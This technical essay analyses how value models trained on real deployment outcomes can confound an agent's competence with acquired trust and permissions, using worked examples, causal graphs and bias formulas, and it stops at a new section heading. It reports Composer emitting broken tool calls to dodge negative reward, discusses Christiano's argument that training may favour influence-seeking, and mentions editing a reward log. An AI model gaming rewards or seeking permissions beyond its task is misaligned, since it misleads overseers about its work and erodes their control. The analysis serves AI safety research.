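# Confounding between competence and acquired influence in value models trained on deployment outcomes

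## Why influence can predict reward without causing it

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by scoring its behaviour and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Many versions also use a value model, which predicts how well the system will do from the situation it is in. Some developers now take the scores from real use, where some users trust the system and have given it wide permissions, while others let it do very little on its own. Training exercises mostly lack this variation. Capable systems tend to succeed, and they also tend to win trust. A value model trained on these records may therefore predict more success wherever the system has trust and permissions, even if these add nothing to the work. This is confounding, in which a shared cause (here, ability) makes one of its effects look like a cause of the other.

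### A coding agent and its value model

A coding agent is a language model that reads a company's code, edits it and runs commands. At first it may only propose changes for an engineer to apply. Later the engineer may grant it write access, which is permission to change the shared code directly. The *policy* is the trained system viewed as a rule for choosing actions in each situation. An episode is one task from start to finish, *reward* is the score for what happened, and *return* is the total reward from a point in the episode to its end. Trainers often give later rewards less weight. *Fitness-Seekers*, a January 2026 essay from Redwood Research on what AI systems might come to want, writes the return as r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on, where γ is the discount. Language-model training usually has a single reward at the end, in which case every step of an episode has the same return.

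*TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training language models to reason, sets out the simplest version. The situation s is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, an action is the next token (a word or part of one), and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The value of a situation is the expected return from there, V(s) = E[G | s], where G is the return. Under a pass-or-fail reward, this is the probability of success. If the coding agent finishes six in ten of the tasks that look like the current one at this stage, the value is 0.6.

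Nobody can observe that probability directly, so trainers estimate it with a *value model*, also called a critic or value function. They run the policy, assign a target of 1 to every situation in a successful attempt and 0 to every situation in a failed one, and train the value model to minimize the squared difference between its predictions and these targets. The average error is smallest when each prediction equals the success rate among situations the model can't distinguish. This procedure ignores why an attempt succeeded, so it treats features that cause success the same as features that merely accompany it.

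Value models also sometimes fit their data poorly. In one response that Wang and colleagues examined, the true chance of success fell by about 0.99 when the language model wrote a false step, but the value model predicted a small rise. A redesigned value model got the direction of such changes right slightly more often. Confounding is a different problem, because it would remain even in a value model that fitted its records perfectly.

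The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the policy does on average in that situation. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, write it as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a and then following the policy. If the coding agent's value is 0.6 and running the tests before editing raises its chance of success to 0.7, running the tests has an advantage of 0.1, and training makes the agent more likely to do it. To estimate the advantage, trainers can use the value model's prediction as a *baseline*, subtracting it from the observed return to reduce noise, or they can use *bootstrapping*, in which the prediction for a later situation replaces a return not yet observed. The choice affects how much a mistaken prediction can distort the policy.

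GRPO, a common training method, does without a value model and instead compares the rewards of several responses to the same prompt. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports experiments in which methods with a value model learned from fewer samples than methods without one. A value model is also useful for training on real use, where an engineer who needs a bug fixed seldom asks for the several independent attempts that GRPO would compare.

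A *deployment outcome* is a result recorded in real use and used as reward, such as a finished task, a rating or a renewed contract. Cursor, which makes a code editor, trains its coding agent Composer on such outcomes. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company serves a version of Composer to users, turns their responses into reward signals and ships a new version as often as every five hours. After such training, the share of Composer's edits that persisted in the code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both figures measure what people did, and an edit can persist because it is good or because nobody looked at it again.

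### Two policies and one pooled record

*Competence* means how well a policy does tasks with access and trust held fixed. *Acquired influence* means the trust, permissions, resources and reliance that a policy has gained during deployment, such as the coding agent's write access. A policy can gain influence without aiming to, so *influence-seeking* refers only to choosing actions because they increase acquired influence.

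Suppose a vendor has run two versions of its coding agent for the same number of episodes. Policy A is weak and succeeds 40% of the time, with or without write access. Policy B is strong and succeeds 80% of the time, again with or without. Engineers have noticed the difference. They let A work with write access in 20% of its episodes and B in 80%. With 1,000 episodes each, the record looks like this:

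| | Successes with access | Successes without access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy A | 80 of 200 (40%) | 320 of 800 (40%) |
| Policy B | 640 of 800 (80%) | 160 of 200 (80%) |
| Both together | 720 of 1,000 (72%) | 480 of 1,000 (48%) |

Access makes no difference within each policy's row, but in the bottom row, episodes with access do 24 points better than those without. The bottom row shows *pooled data*, which is training data gathered from several policies, versions or settings and treated as one set. The gap arises because B is 40 points better and supplies 80% of the episodes with access but only 20% of those without: 0.40 × (0.80 − 0.20) = 0.24. If the policies were equally good, or if engineers had granted access without regard to quality, there would be no gap.

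If a trainer keeps the version label and splits the record by version, the gap disappears. Textbook practice also avoids pooling to some degree. The critic described in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) estimates the return of the current policy only, and trainers refit it after each batch of attempts. Cursor's five-hour cycle likewise keeps the data close to the version in training. That removes the difference between A and B, but a single version can be strong on web applications and weak on old embedded code, and the web team will be the one that grants access, so access still predicts reward. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) explains that fresh data from the current policy reveal the effects of its own actions, but other features of the situation can still correlate with reward without causing it.

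### Seeing access and setting it

The 24-point gap reflects how well write access predicts success, which is different from how success would change if every episode were given write access. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, distinguishes the two with the do-operator. P(success | access) is the success rate among episodes that had access, while P(success | do(access)) is the rate we would see if every episode were given it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes an intervention as a process that overrides a variable's usual causes and leaves everything else in place, as a coin flip does when it decides which patients in a drug trial get the drug.

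If all 2,000 episodes had access, policy A would succeed in 400 and policy B in 800, for a success rate of 60%. If none had access, the rate would also be 60%. The difference under do() is therefore zero, although the observed difference is 24 points. The do() comparison covers the whole set of episodes. Whether a particular failed task would have succeeded with access is a separate question, which *Causal Inference* (2025), a review of the field, classes as counterfactual.

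Competence is a *confounder*, a common cause of two quantities that makes them correlate even if neither affects the other. The link between access and success is a *spurious association*, a correlation that would vanish if someone set one of the two independently. Deng and colleagues give an example from recommender systems, where an item's popularity increases both how often users see it and how often they click on it. A system that wrongly treats exposure as a cause of clicks may recommend only what is already popular.

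### Three graphs behind the same numbers

In a causal graph, arrows run from causes to effects. The graph for deployed agents needs four nodes: competence, acquired influence, the quality of the work, and the recorded reward. Arrows run from competence to quality and from quality to reward. Another runs from competence to influence, since people trust agents that do well. Whether influence affects any of the other three is an open question.

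Competence causes both. No arrow leaves influence. This is the case of policies A and B.

Influence improves the quality of the agent's work, so the causal diagram has an arrow from influence to quality. For example, with write access the agent can run the full test suite, see what it broke and repair it.

Influence makes scoring more lenient, so it raises reward even when the quality of the agent's work stays the same. Engineers who have come to trust the agent check its changes less closely and mark more of them as done.

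The arrows can coexist, and real deployments probably contain some of each. The pure cases can still produce identical pooled records. Imagine a single policy whose access a coin toss decides. If access raises its true success rate from 48% to 72%, the record shows 720 successes in 1,000 episodes with access and 480 in 1,000 without. If instead the agent does 48% of tasks correctly either way, and trusting engineers wave through enough bad work to record 72%, the record is the same again. The differences appear only on comparing access for every episode with access for none:

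| | Competence causes both | Influence helps the work | Influence makes scoring lenient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gap in the pooled record | 24 points | 24 points | 24 points |
| Effect of access on recorded reward | 0 | 24 points | 24 points |
| Effect of access on tasks done correctly | 0 | 24 points | 0 |

Only the first column describes confounding. Where influence helps the work, a value model that predicts more reward with access is right about both the reward and its cause, though a developer may have other reasons for not wanting an agent that pursues permissions. Where influence makes the scoring more lenient, the value model is still right about the reward, but the reward itself is faulty. Cursor encountered reward faults of this general kind, though trust didn't cause them. Its trainers at first discarded examples with invalid tool calls (malformed requests to read a file or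 run a command), so Composer learned to avoid negative reward by emitting broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

More data of the same sort would not help distinguish the columns. Pearl argues that statistical methods alone cannot detect or correct confounding, because every causal conclusion rests on some causal assumption that observational data cannot test. Splitting the record by version works for A and B only if the label captures whatever affects both access and success. It is also unsafe to hold fixed everything that correlates with both. The number of test runs may rise with access and with success, but if access makes the test runs possible, they are part of how access affects success, and holding them fixed would hide a real effect.

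### Christiano's argument and a further question

Later writers have built on Paul Christiano's argument in *What failure looks like* (2019) that training might favour influence-seeking. Machine learning searches through many policies and keeps the ones that score well. If the search finds a policy that understands the world and seeks influence, for whatever reason, that policy will score well too, because doing well on the training objective is a good strategy for obtaining influence. The score therefore does not distinguish it from a policy that just aims to do the job.

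Christiano did not claim to know how often this would happen. One reason for worry is that many different goals would lead a policy to seek influence, whereas the intended goal is a narrow target. One reason for reassurance is that training makes small changes to policies that already work, so a policy might be doing roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to benefit from seeking influence. Christiano thought this reassurance was limited, because once a policy is that sophisticated and still understands its goal imperfectly, making it seek influence slightly more is as good a modification as making it understand the goal slightly better. Christiano found it very plausible that influence-seeking would arise by default, and possible, though less likely, that it would almost always arise even with a concerted effort to prevent it.

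*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, 2025) recasts arguments of this type as a causal graph in which actions lead to reward and reward leads to "influence through deployment". Influence here means the hold that a pattern of computation has on the AI's later behaviour, not permissions from users. In this model, training favours motivations that seek correlates of being selected. A footnote adds that the correlation has to survive the AI's attempts to act on it. Its example is the reward number stored in a log file. Passing the tests raises both the logged number and the reward that training uses, so the two are correlated, but an AI that edits the log gains nothing in training.

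Christiano's argument does not depend on a mistake in the training signal, because the signal rewards good work and the influence-seeker does good work. Confounding raises the further question of whether a value model could reward influence even where influence does not help. A value model fitted to the pooled record of A and B, with access but not competence as an input, would predict 24 points more success with write access than without. If the policy's updates treated that difference as the result of gaining access, training could push an agent to request permissions that do not improve its work. The agent would need no plan or prior wish for influence, since the push would come from the value model's estimate.

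## How AI systems in use come by trust and access

Engineers seldom measure an agent's competence before they give it write access. They watch it finish a few tasks, loosen a restriction, try it on something harder, and after a while stop doing that kind of work themselves. Competence leads to acquired influence through steps like these. Access also depends on other factors, such as how long a person has used the tool, and these change how strongly access predicts success.

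### From good results to wider permissions

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes a formal version of the process for people and AI agents who delegate work to one another. It defines *reputation* as the verifiable history of what an agent has done, and *trust* as one client's belief that the agent can do a particular task as intended. An agent with a poor reputation would work under spending caps and mandatory oversight, while one with a good reputation would work with little intervention. An agent with a high enough reputation score could receive standing permissions for routine, reversible tasks, and would lose them if its score dropped suddenly. The design is for future systems, but an engineer who loosens an agent's restrictions after it performs well for a week is following much the same rule.

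Such a rule makes access depend on competence even though nobody observes competence directly. Suppose an engineer tries an agent on two tasks and grants write access if it completes both. An agent that succeeds 40% of the time passes with probability 0.4² = 0.16, and an agent that succeeds 80% of the time passes with probability 0.8² = 0.64. If each kind of agent makes up half of those tried, agents with access will succeed on 72% of their later tasks and agents without it on 52%, even if access has no effect on success.

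The gap grows when engineers test agents more carefully. If they require at least four successes in five tasks, the weaker agent passes 9% of the time and the stronger one 74%. The later success rates are then 76% with access and 49% without. Because a longer trial sorts the agents better, access becomes a better indicator of competence, and a value model trained on the results would learn a stronger link between access and success.

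Reputation scores can also be manipulated, which would make an agent's access a weaker sign of its competence. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns that an agent could inflate its score by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, and that a client could damage a competitor's agent by falsely reporting failures.

Public code projects offer some evidence that an AI agent's track record is linked to whether its work is accepted. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Merged, Not Measured*, studied 1,262 fixes that six coding agents proposed to make software run faster. Agents submit fixes as pull requests, which a project's maintainers can merge or reject. Acceptance rose with the agent's track record in the same repository (a project's store of code), from 31–37% at the low end to 70% at the high end. It also rose from 33% to 84% with the share of other agent pull requests that the repository had already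 merged. The researchers detected no difference between merged and rejected fixes in their tests, measurements or descriptions, though merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed.

These numbers may arise because an agent suits some projects better than others, because maintainers relax once earlier changes have worked, or because some maintainers merge almost anything. When Qi and colleagues reran 30 merged fixes, 18 delivered the improvement they promised, while nine gave no significant gain or made performance worse. A trainer who used merges as reward would therefore reward the maintainers' habits as well as the agent's work. A contributor's standing also affected acceptance before coding agents existed. Qi and colleagues cite a 2014 analysis of 659,501 pull requests, in which Tsay and colleagues found that a contributor's earlier dealings with a project raised acceptance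 more than including tests did.

### Harder tasks and growing reliance

People who trust an agent give it more difficult work. Anthropic (2025), which develops the Claude models, surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them for *How AI Is Transforming Work at Anthropic*. Many described starting with simple questions and delegating more complex tasks over time. In internal transcripts of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, average task complexity rose from 3.2 to 3.8 on a five-point scale between February and August 2025. The longest chain of actions without human input in each transcript rose from 9.8 to 21.2 actions on average, and the number of human turns fell from 6.2 to 4.1. The models also improved over those months, so the changes could reflect growing trust, growing competence or both. The survey was not anonymous, and people with strong opinions about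 Claude may have been more likely to answer it.

Harder tasks lower the success rate of trusted agents, which weakens the link between access and success. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) found that maintainers accepted 82.1% of agents' documentation changes but only 66.1% of their new features. Over time, new features grew by 9.8 percentage points as a share of the work of Devin, one of the five agents studied. Devin's acceptance rate still climbed from about 60% to about 80% over 32 weeks, so its ability may have improved more than the acceptance rate suggests.

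Task difficulty could hide confounding in the same way. If the tasks that came with write access in the earlier two-policy example were harder, and lowered both policies' success rates by 15 points, the pooled gap would shrink from 24 points to 9. A 24-point drop would eliminate the gap, and a larger drop would make access predict failure. A value model that could estimate difficulty from the prompt might correct for this, and it would then link access to success more strongly than the raw record does.

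Reliance is probably the slowest of these changes to reverse. Staff at Anthropic estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have happened without it, although more than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. Some worried about losing the coding skills they needed to supervise Claude. If those skills fade, people will grant access with less evidence about whether the agent should still have it, and their records of outcomes will be less reliable too.

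### Earlier reward causes later influence

In all these steps, influence follows success. Competence (C) raises the reward in one episode (Rₜ), which raises the agent's influence at the start of the next (Iₜ₊₁). Competence also raises the next episode's reward (Rₜ₊₁). The resulting path, Iₜ₊₁ ← Rₜ ← C → Rₜ₊₁, makes influence predict the next reward even if there is no arrow between them.

Reverse causation can also enter the data when permissions are recorded too late. Suppose a vendor pairs each customer's contract renewal with the permissions on file at the end of the year. Some customers will have renewed in June and widened the agent's permissions in July because they were happy with it. Permissions would then predict a renewal that came before them. Recording permissions at the start of each episode prevents this, but access can still change during a long episode. An engineer may grant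 access halfway through a task after seeing that most of the tests already pass, in which case the early progress explains both the access and the eventual success.

Mallen and Shlegeris's behavioral selection model has a similar arrow, from reward to "influence through deployment". In their example, a coding agent's reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, which rates its answers. Training strengthens the patterns of computation that produced highly rewarded actions, so those patterns have more influence on what the agent does once it is in use. Developers filter further by testing the trained model and deciding whether to release it.

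This differs from the influence users grant, but in both cases the reward comes before the influence it leads to. If training continues during deployment, each node in the graph needs a date, because influence gained this month can shape the actions that earn next month's reward.

### How trust grows with a user's experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares Claude Code users with different amounts of experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking permission for each step, in roughly 20% of sessions. People with 750 sessions used it in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around 10 sessions. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.) Experienced users seem to have moved from approving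 each action in advance to watching and stepping in. Permission and oversight can therefore rise together, which a single score for influence would hide.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest turns (the 99.9th percentile) grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth across model releases. If competence alone determined how long people let the agent run, turn length should have jumped with each new model. Anthropic suggests that regular users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed. The longest turns became somewhat shorter after mid-January. The number of users doubled around that time, and people may have returned from the holidays to more tightly defined work.

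Self-selection limits what the auto-approval figures show, because the people who reach 750 sessions are those who chose to keep using Claude Code. If 20 of 100 new users always auto-approve, 80 never do, and 50 of those 80 quit, the share who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40% without anyone changing their mind. Experience is also confounded with time, since a person's 750th session comes later than their first and may use a newer model. And because Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, some people may have wanted auto-approval from the start and only later found the setting.

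Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Greater competence probably explains part of the fall in interventions, since a better agent needs less correction. But the staff also had four more months of practice, which could have both improved their results and made them more willing to leave the agent alone.

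A user's skill seems to affect how often the agent succeeds. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. Apparent novices at a task reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for people with at least intermediate knowledge. Skilled users also have the agent do more per instruction. Each prompt from a novice set off about five actions, compared with 12 for an expert. Skill can therefore act as a common cause of success and access, in much the same way as the agent's competence. If experience changed access but not success, it would weaken the confounding, because some access would then be unrelated to how well the agent did.

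The success rates are for sessions with similar kinds of work, task values and dates, so easier tasks are unlikely to explain the whole gap. But Anthropic had a model judge both expertise and success from the same transcripts, which could exaggerate the link. Expertise at a task is also different from experience with the tool.

### Empowerment and performance across models

Influence can also mean how much an agent's actions change its surroundings, whatever people have allowed it to do. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, measured this as *empowerment*. In a situation sₜ, they define it as

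I(aₜ; s\* | sₜ) = E[ log ( P(s\* | sₜ, aₜ) / P(s\* | sₜ) ) ],

where aₜ is the agent's action and s\* is the situation a random number of steps later, with nearer steps more likely. The ratio measures how much better one can predict the later situation after learning which action the agent took. An agent that chooses equally often between two doors has one bit of empowerment if they lead to different rooms, and none if they lead to the same room. *Effective empowerment* averages this quantity over the situations that the agent reaches under its own policy.

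Estimating these probabilities by counting fails with text, because many different sentences can describe one situation. Song and colleagues instead use a language model to turn each observation and action into a list of numbers. They then train a scoring system to pick out the true later observation from among unrelated ones, once with the action as an input and once without it. They estimate empowerment as the average difference between the two scores, without using rewards. In two simple games where they could also compute empowerment directly, the estimates had a rank correlation of 0.80–0.94 with the direct values.

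They then ran four models, all now several generations old, on WebArena, a set of simulated websites. Empowerment correlated with reward at 0.83–0.94 on three of the four sites they tested, though each figure rests on only four models. They found no clear relationship on the shopping site, perhaps because its tasks depended more on reasoning about prices than on navigating the site. Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was 0.39.

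Empowerment did not always rise with model size. In the games, it rose with size among Qwen2.5 models but not among Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 models. In a customer-service test with airline tasks, it rose from 0.59 to 0.74 as Qwen2.5 grew from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On retail tasks, which all the models nearly always failed, empowerment fell as model size increased. Smaller models invented invalid commands and got back a variety of error messages, which the estimator counted as control.

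Ability would produce this sort of correlation across models as a common cause, since more capable models both complete more tasks and control their surroundings better. Suppose ability has a correlation of 0.9 with both empowerment and reward, the relationships are linear, and nothing else connects empowerment and reward. Empowerment and reward will then have a correlation of 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though empowerment has no effect on reward.

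Some of the experiments changed the agent's ability directly. Removing the instruction to reason step by step lowered an agent's empowerment in the Tower of Hanoi puzzle from 0.29 to 0.09 bits, and reward generally moved with empowerment across such changes. This is evidence that reasoning affects both. To test whether empowerment affects reward, researchers would have to change what the agent's actions can achieve while keeping the model and the task's difficulty the same. Song and colleagues added obstacles and disks to the games, which lowered both empowerment and reward but also made the games harder.

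One experiment came closer to acquired influence by requiring agents to find and enter a password before they could use an online shop's administration pages. GPT-4o, with a memory of one previous step, logged in on 137 of 182 attempts, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini never did. The average estimated empowerment was 0.268 bits for entering valid login details and −0.094 bits for entering invalid ones. (True empowerment cannot be negative, but the estimate can.) The more capable model gained more access, and the access helped because the tasks required it. The example therefore combines a common cause, capability, with a real effect of influence.

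Empowerment is only a rough measure of acquired influence. It measures what an agent's actions change within an episode, whereas trust and permissions build up across episodes and depend on other people. A permission that the agent never uses adds nothing to its effective empowerment. Song and colleagues acknowledge that the measure misses indirect influence over what others believe and decide, which would include persuading someone to grant access. The measure also counts control that nobody meant to grant. A Qwen2.5 model left the simulated site for outside websites in about 40% of its attempts at the Reddit tasks. This raised its empowerment score even though it failed the tasks.

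### Where competence varies in training data

Differences in competence cause confounding only where access varies with competence. This can happen between versions of an agent, between models that a company runs side by side (a fleet), and within a single policy's record.

| What differs | Why success varies | Why access may vary with it | Present with only one policy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
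| Version | Newer versions are often better | Users widen permissions as results improve | No, except for access that earlier versions earned |
| Model in a fleet | Some models are stronger | Operators give stronger models more freedom | No |
| Task type | The agent does some kinds of work better | Teams with suitable work trust it more | Yes |
| User | Skilled users get better results | Skilled users delegate more per instruction | Yes |
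| Setup | Memory and tools affect what the agent can do | Users extend the setups that work | Yes |

Even a single policy can show large differences. In Pinna and colleagues' data, acceptance of OpenAI Codex's pull requests ranged from 59.6% for tests to 88.6% for routine chores. That is a spread of 29 points, compared with 16 points between the overall rates of the five agents (61.6% to 77.9%). Setup can matter even more. In the login experiment, GPT-4o failed all 20 attempts when it had no memory of earlier steps. With a single policy, then, the confounder is how well it does a given kind of task for a given user with a given setup.

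Developers who reuse older records, as in robot training on mixed deployment data, reintroduce the differences between versions into their data. Even without old records, a new version can inherit trust from earlier ones. When Cursor ships a new version of Composer within hours of the last, users are unlikely to reset the permissions they have already given. Those permissions reflect how earlier versions did on each user's work, and the new version will probably do well on many of the same kinds of work. Access can therefore predict the new version's success before it has completed any tasks.

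## What a value model learns when competence is left out

When a value model's inputs cover write access but not competence, its estimate of the effect of write access includes some of the effect of competence. In a simple linear model, a short formula gives the size of this error.

### The slope on influence

Let C be competence, I acquired influence and R reward, each measured from its average. Suppose that

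I = aC + u

R = βI + gC + e

Here a is the influence people grant for each unit of competence, g is the reward each unit of competence adds, and β is the reward each unit of influence adds by itself. The terms u and e cover everything else that affects influence and reward, such as luck or how long a user has had the tool. They are independent of competence and of each other.

A value model that sees only I and minimizes squared error learns a slope equal to the covariance of I and R divided by the variance of I. The second equation gives Cov(I, R) = β·Var(I) + g·Cov(I, C). Because u is independent of C, Cov(I, C) = a·Var(C) and Var(I) = a²·Var(C) + Var(u). Dividing gives

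slope = β + g·a·Var(C) / (a²·Var(C) + Var(u)).

If β is 0 and every other quantity is 1, the slope is 0.5, so the value model predicts half a unit more reward for each extra unit of influence, even though influence has no effect on reward. The formula also reproduces the gap between policies A and B. If A has competence 0 and B has competence 1, then g is 0.40, a is 0.60, and competence and access both have variance 0.25, so the slope is 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.24.

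The first term of the formula, β, is the real effect of influence. Economists call the second term omitted-variable bias. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) defines it as the difference between a "short" regression, which leaves the confounder out, and a "long" one, which includes it.

The bias exists only if competence both raises reward and wins influence, which means g and a are both nonzero. It grows with Var(C), the spread of competence in the data. If Var(C) is 4 instead of 1, the slope is 0.8. The bias shrinks as Var(u) grows, because influence is weaker evidence of competence when people grant more of it for unrelated reasons. If Var(u) is 9, the slope is 0.1. Doubling a from 1 to 2 lowers the slope to 0.4, because the same difference in competence now corresponds to twice the difference in influence, but it also makes influence a better predictor of reward.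 For a policy one standard deviation above average in influence, the value model now predicts 0.89 more reward than average, up from 0.71.

If competence does not vary, Var(C) is 0 and the slope is β, just as the gap between A and B would vanish if the two were equally good. (Policy confounding, a spurious association created by a policy's own regular behaviour, can still occur.)

The bias can reverse the sign of the learned slope. Suppose each unit of influence lowers reward by 0.3, perhaps because trusting engineers stop giving useful feedback. If the other quantities are all 1, the value model learns a slope of +0.2. Training does not correct such mistakes, because the biased slope predicts reward more accurately. In the original example, where β is 0, a slope of 0.5 gives an average squared error of 1.5, while the causally correct slope of 0 gives 2.0.

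Real value models are not linear, but they are biased in the same way. A value model that fits its data perfectly predicts βI + g·E[C | I], where E[C | I] is the average competence of policies with that much influence. Chernozhukov and colleagues extend the theory to regressions that use machine learning. The bias depends on how much of the variation in influence the omitted confounder explains, how much it explains of the variation in reward that influence leaves over, and how strongly the two errors caused by omitting it are correlated. In the example, competence explains half of the variation in influence and a third of the leftover variation in reward, which gives the same bias of 0.5. If a developer could show that competence explained at most a tenth of each, and the amounts of both were unchanged, the bias could be no larger than about 0.09.

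A strong confounder can also cause no bias. Suppose engineers gave wide access to the strongest agents and also to the weakest, which they used only on throwaway code. If average competence were then the same at every level of access, access would not predict reward.

Football analysts have found this problem in real data. An expected-goals model predicts the chance that a shot will score from features such as its distance and angle, but not the shooter's identity. Davis and Robberechts (2024) point out in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability* that good finishers take more than their share of the shots in the data. The model therefore rates their typical shots too highly for an average player, though analysts often read its predictions as an average player's chances. In one simulation, Davis and Robberechts trained a model without Lionel Messi's shots and found that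 Messi had scored 127.6 goals more than predicted. After they added 4,000 simulated shots by a player who finished 25% better than average, the surplus fell to 120.8 because the model's predictions for Messi's shots had risen.

### A noisy record of competence

Developers usually have some record of competence, such as a benchmark score. Let W = C + v, where v is a measurement error that is independent of everything else. If the value model sees both I and W, its slope on influence becomes

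β + g·(a/Var(u)) / (1/Var(C) + a²/Var(u) + 1/Var(v)).

Each term in the denominator measures a source of information about competence: its known spread, the policy's influence, and the record. A more accurate record makes the last term larger and the slope smaller. With β at 0 and everything else but Var(v) at 1, the slopes are:

| Error in the record, Var(v) | Slope on influence | Slope on the record |
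| --- | --- | --- |
| No record | 0.50 | – |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0 (perfect record) | 0 | 1 |

Some bias remains unless the benchmark score measures competence perfectly. When the score is imperfect and two agents have the same score, but one has much more influence, that agent is probably more competent, and the value model is right to predict more reward for it.

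The same thing happens with the version labels for policies A and B. Correct labels remove the 24-point gap completely. If a random 5% of the labels are wrong, splitting the record by label still leaves a gap of 6.4 points between episodes with and without access. If 20% are wrong, the gap is 17.6 points, so the labels remove only about a quarter of the bias.

In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt reduced it only to 0.33. The ratings had a reliability of 0.40, meaning 40% of their variance reflected the actual temperature. The spurious link remained statistically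 significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

Psychologists conventionally accept a reliability of about 0.8, which corresponds to an error variance of 0.25 and a slope of 0.17 in the table above. Westfall and Yarkoni also found that larger samples make false findings more likely. The leftover association exists in the data, so a larger sample detects it more reliably. Training a value model on more episodes of the same kind would give a more precise estimate of the wrong slope.

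### Long transcripts

A value model for a language-model agent usually has access to everything the agent has written so far, and each step gives some evidence of competence. If every step were an independent reading of competence with an error variance of 1, the slope on influence in the example would be 1/(n + 2) after n steps, or about 0.08 after ten steps and 0.01 after a hundred. The slope would be largest at the start of an episode, when the value model has little input beyond the prompt and the agent's permissions.

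Evidence accumulates this way because competence persists through the whole episode. Bruns-Smith (2022), in *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain*, separates hidden causes that change independently at every step from hidden causes that persist, such as a patient's social and economic position when medical records omit it. Persistent causes, such as competence, make it far harder to work out from old records how well a new policy would do.

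Persistence also helps, because long episodes can reveal the hidden cause. *Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization under Confounding* (2022) describes a method for hidden causes that stay fixed within each episode. It sorts the episodes into groups that seem to share a cause, so a trainer can estimate values or improve a policy for each group separately. The method's guarantee holds only if the episodes are long enough, and the required length grows with the logarithm of the number of episodes.

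Steps in a real transcript are not independent readings, however. Strong and weak agents may handle the routine part of a task in the same way. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave a mathematics problem to two models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and one with 4 billion. Both set up the problem correctly and worked out, in nearly identical steps, that the unknown number had to lie either on a line or on a circle. The larger model then used a geometric shortcut and got the answer, while the smaller one tried a longer calculation and made mistakes. The researchers put the chance of success from the shared midpoint near one for the larger model and near zero for the smaller, so a value model that saw only the text could not have been right about both.

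In the example, if all the readings share an error with variance 0.25, the slope cannot fall below 0.17, however many steps there are. A value model given long transcripts is therefore less confounded than one given only permissions, but it is still confounded.

Transcripts also contain the results of access, such as the test runs that write access makes possible, and a value model can attribute a real effect of access to these results instead. The slope on access can then be too small even though leaving out competence still biases it upward. Correlations alone do not reveal when this happens. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* notes that three variables can have the same correlations whichever way causation runs between two of them.

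### One policy with uneven skills

Training the value model only on the newest version of an agent still leaves differences in the agent's competence between kinds of work. Suppose the version succeeds on 80% of web tasks and 60% of embedded-code tasks, and handles equal numbers of each. The web team gives it write access in 70% of its tasks, and the embedded team in 30%. Even if write access has no effect on success, the agent succeeds in 74% of episodes with access and 66% of episodes without.

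The prompt will usually show whether a task involves web or embedded code, and a value model that uses this information will not learn the 8-point gap. Other differences are harder to see. For example, the agent may work well with one company's undocumented build system and badly with another's. Engineers at the first company will get good results and give the agent wider permissions, but the prompt may not explain why.

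An overall score for the policy does not help here. Davis and Robberechts give the example of Paul Pogba, who scored 17 goals from 242 shots over five seasons, when the model predicted about 21, but scored more than predicted from 25 to 35 yards. An overall rating would underestimate his long shots and overestimate the rest. When the researchers looked at the long shots one season at a time, they had too few to draw a conclusion. A developer who keeps separate records for each kind of task has the same difficulty, because each record is shorter and so noisier.

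The formula shows how much bias remains within one policy. If competence is the sum of a policy-wide part and a part that varies between tasks, each with a variance of 0.5, the total variance is still 1. Data pooled from many policies then give a slope of 0.5, as before. Within one policy only the task-specific part varies, so the slope is 0.5 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.33, which is two thirds of the pooled bias even though the variance in competence has halved.

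The result also depends on how people grant access. If they go only by an agent's overall reputation, access is unrelated to the task-specific part of competence, and the slope within one policy is zero. The remaining bias comes from engineers who watch the agent work on their own code and then loosen its restrictions.

### V0 and the policy's past results

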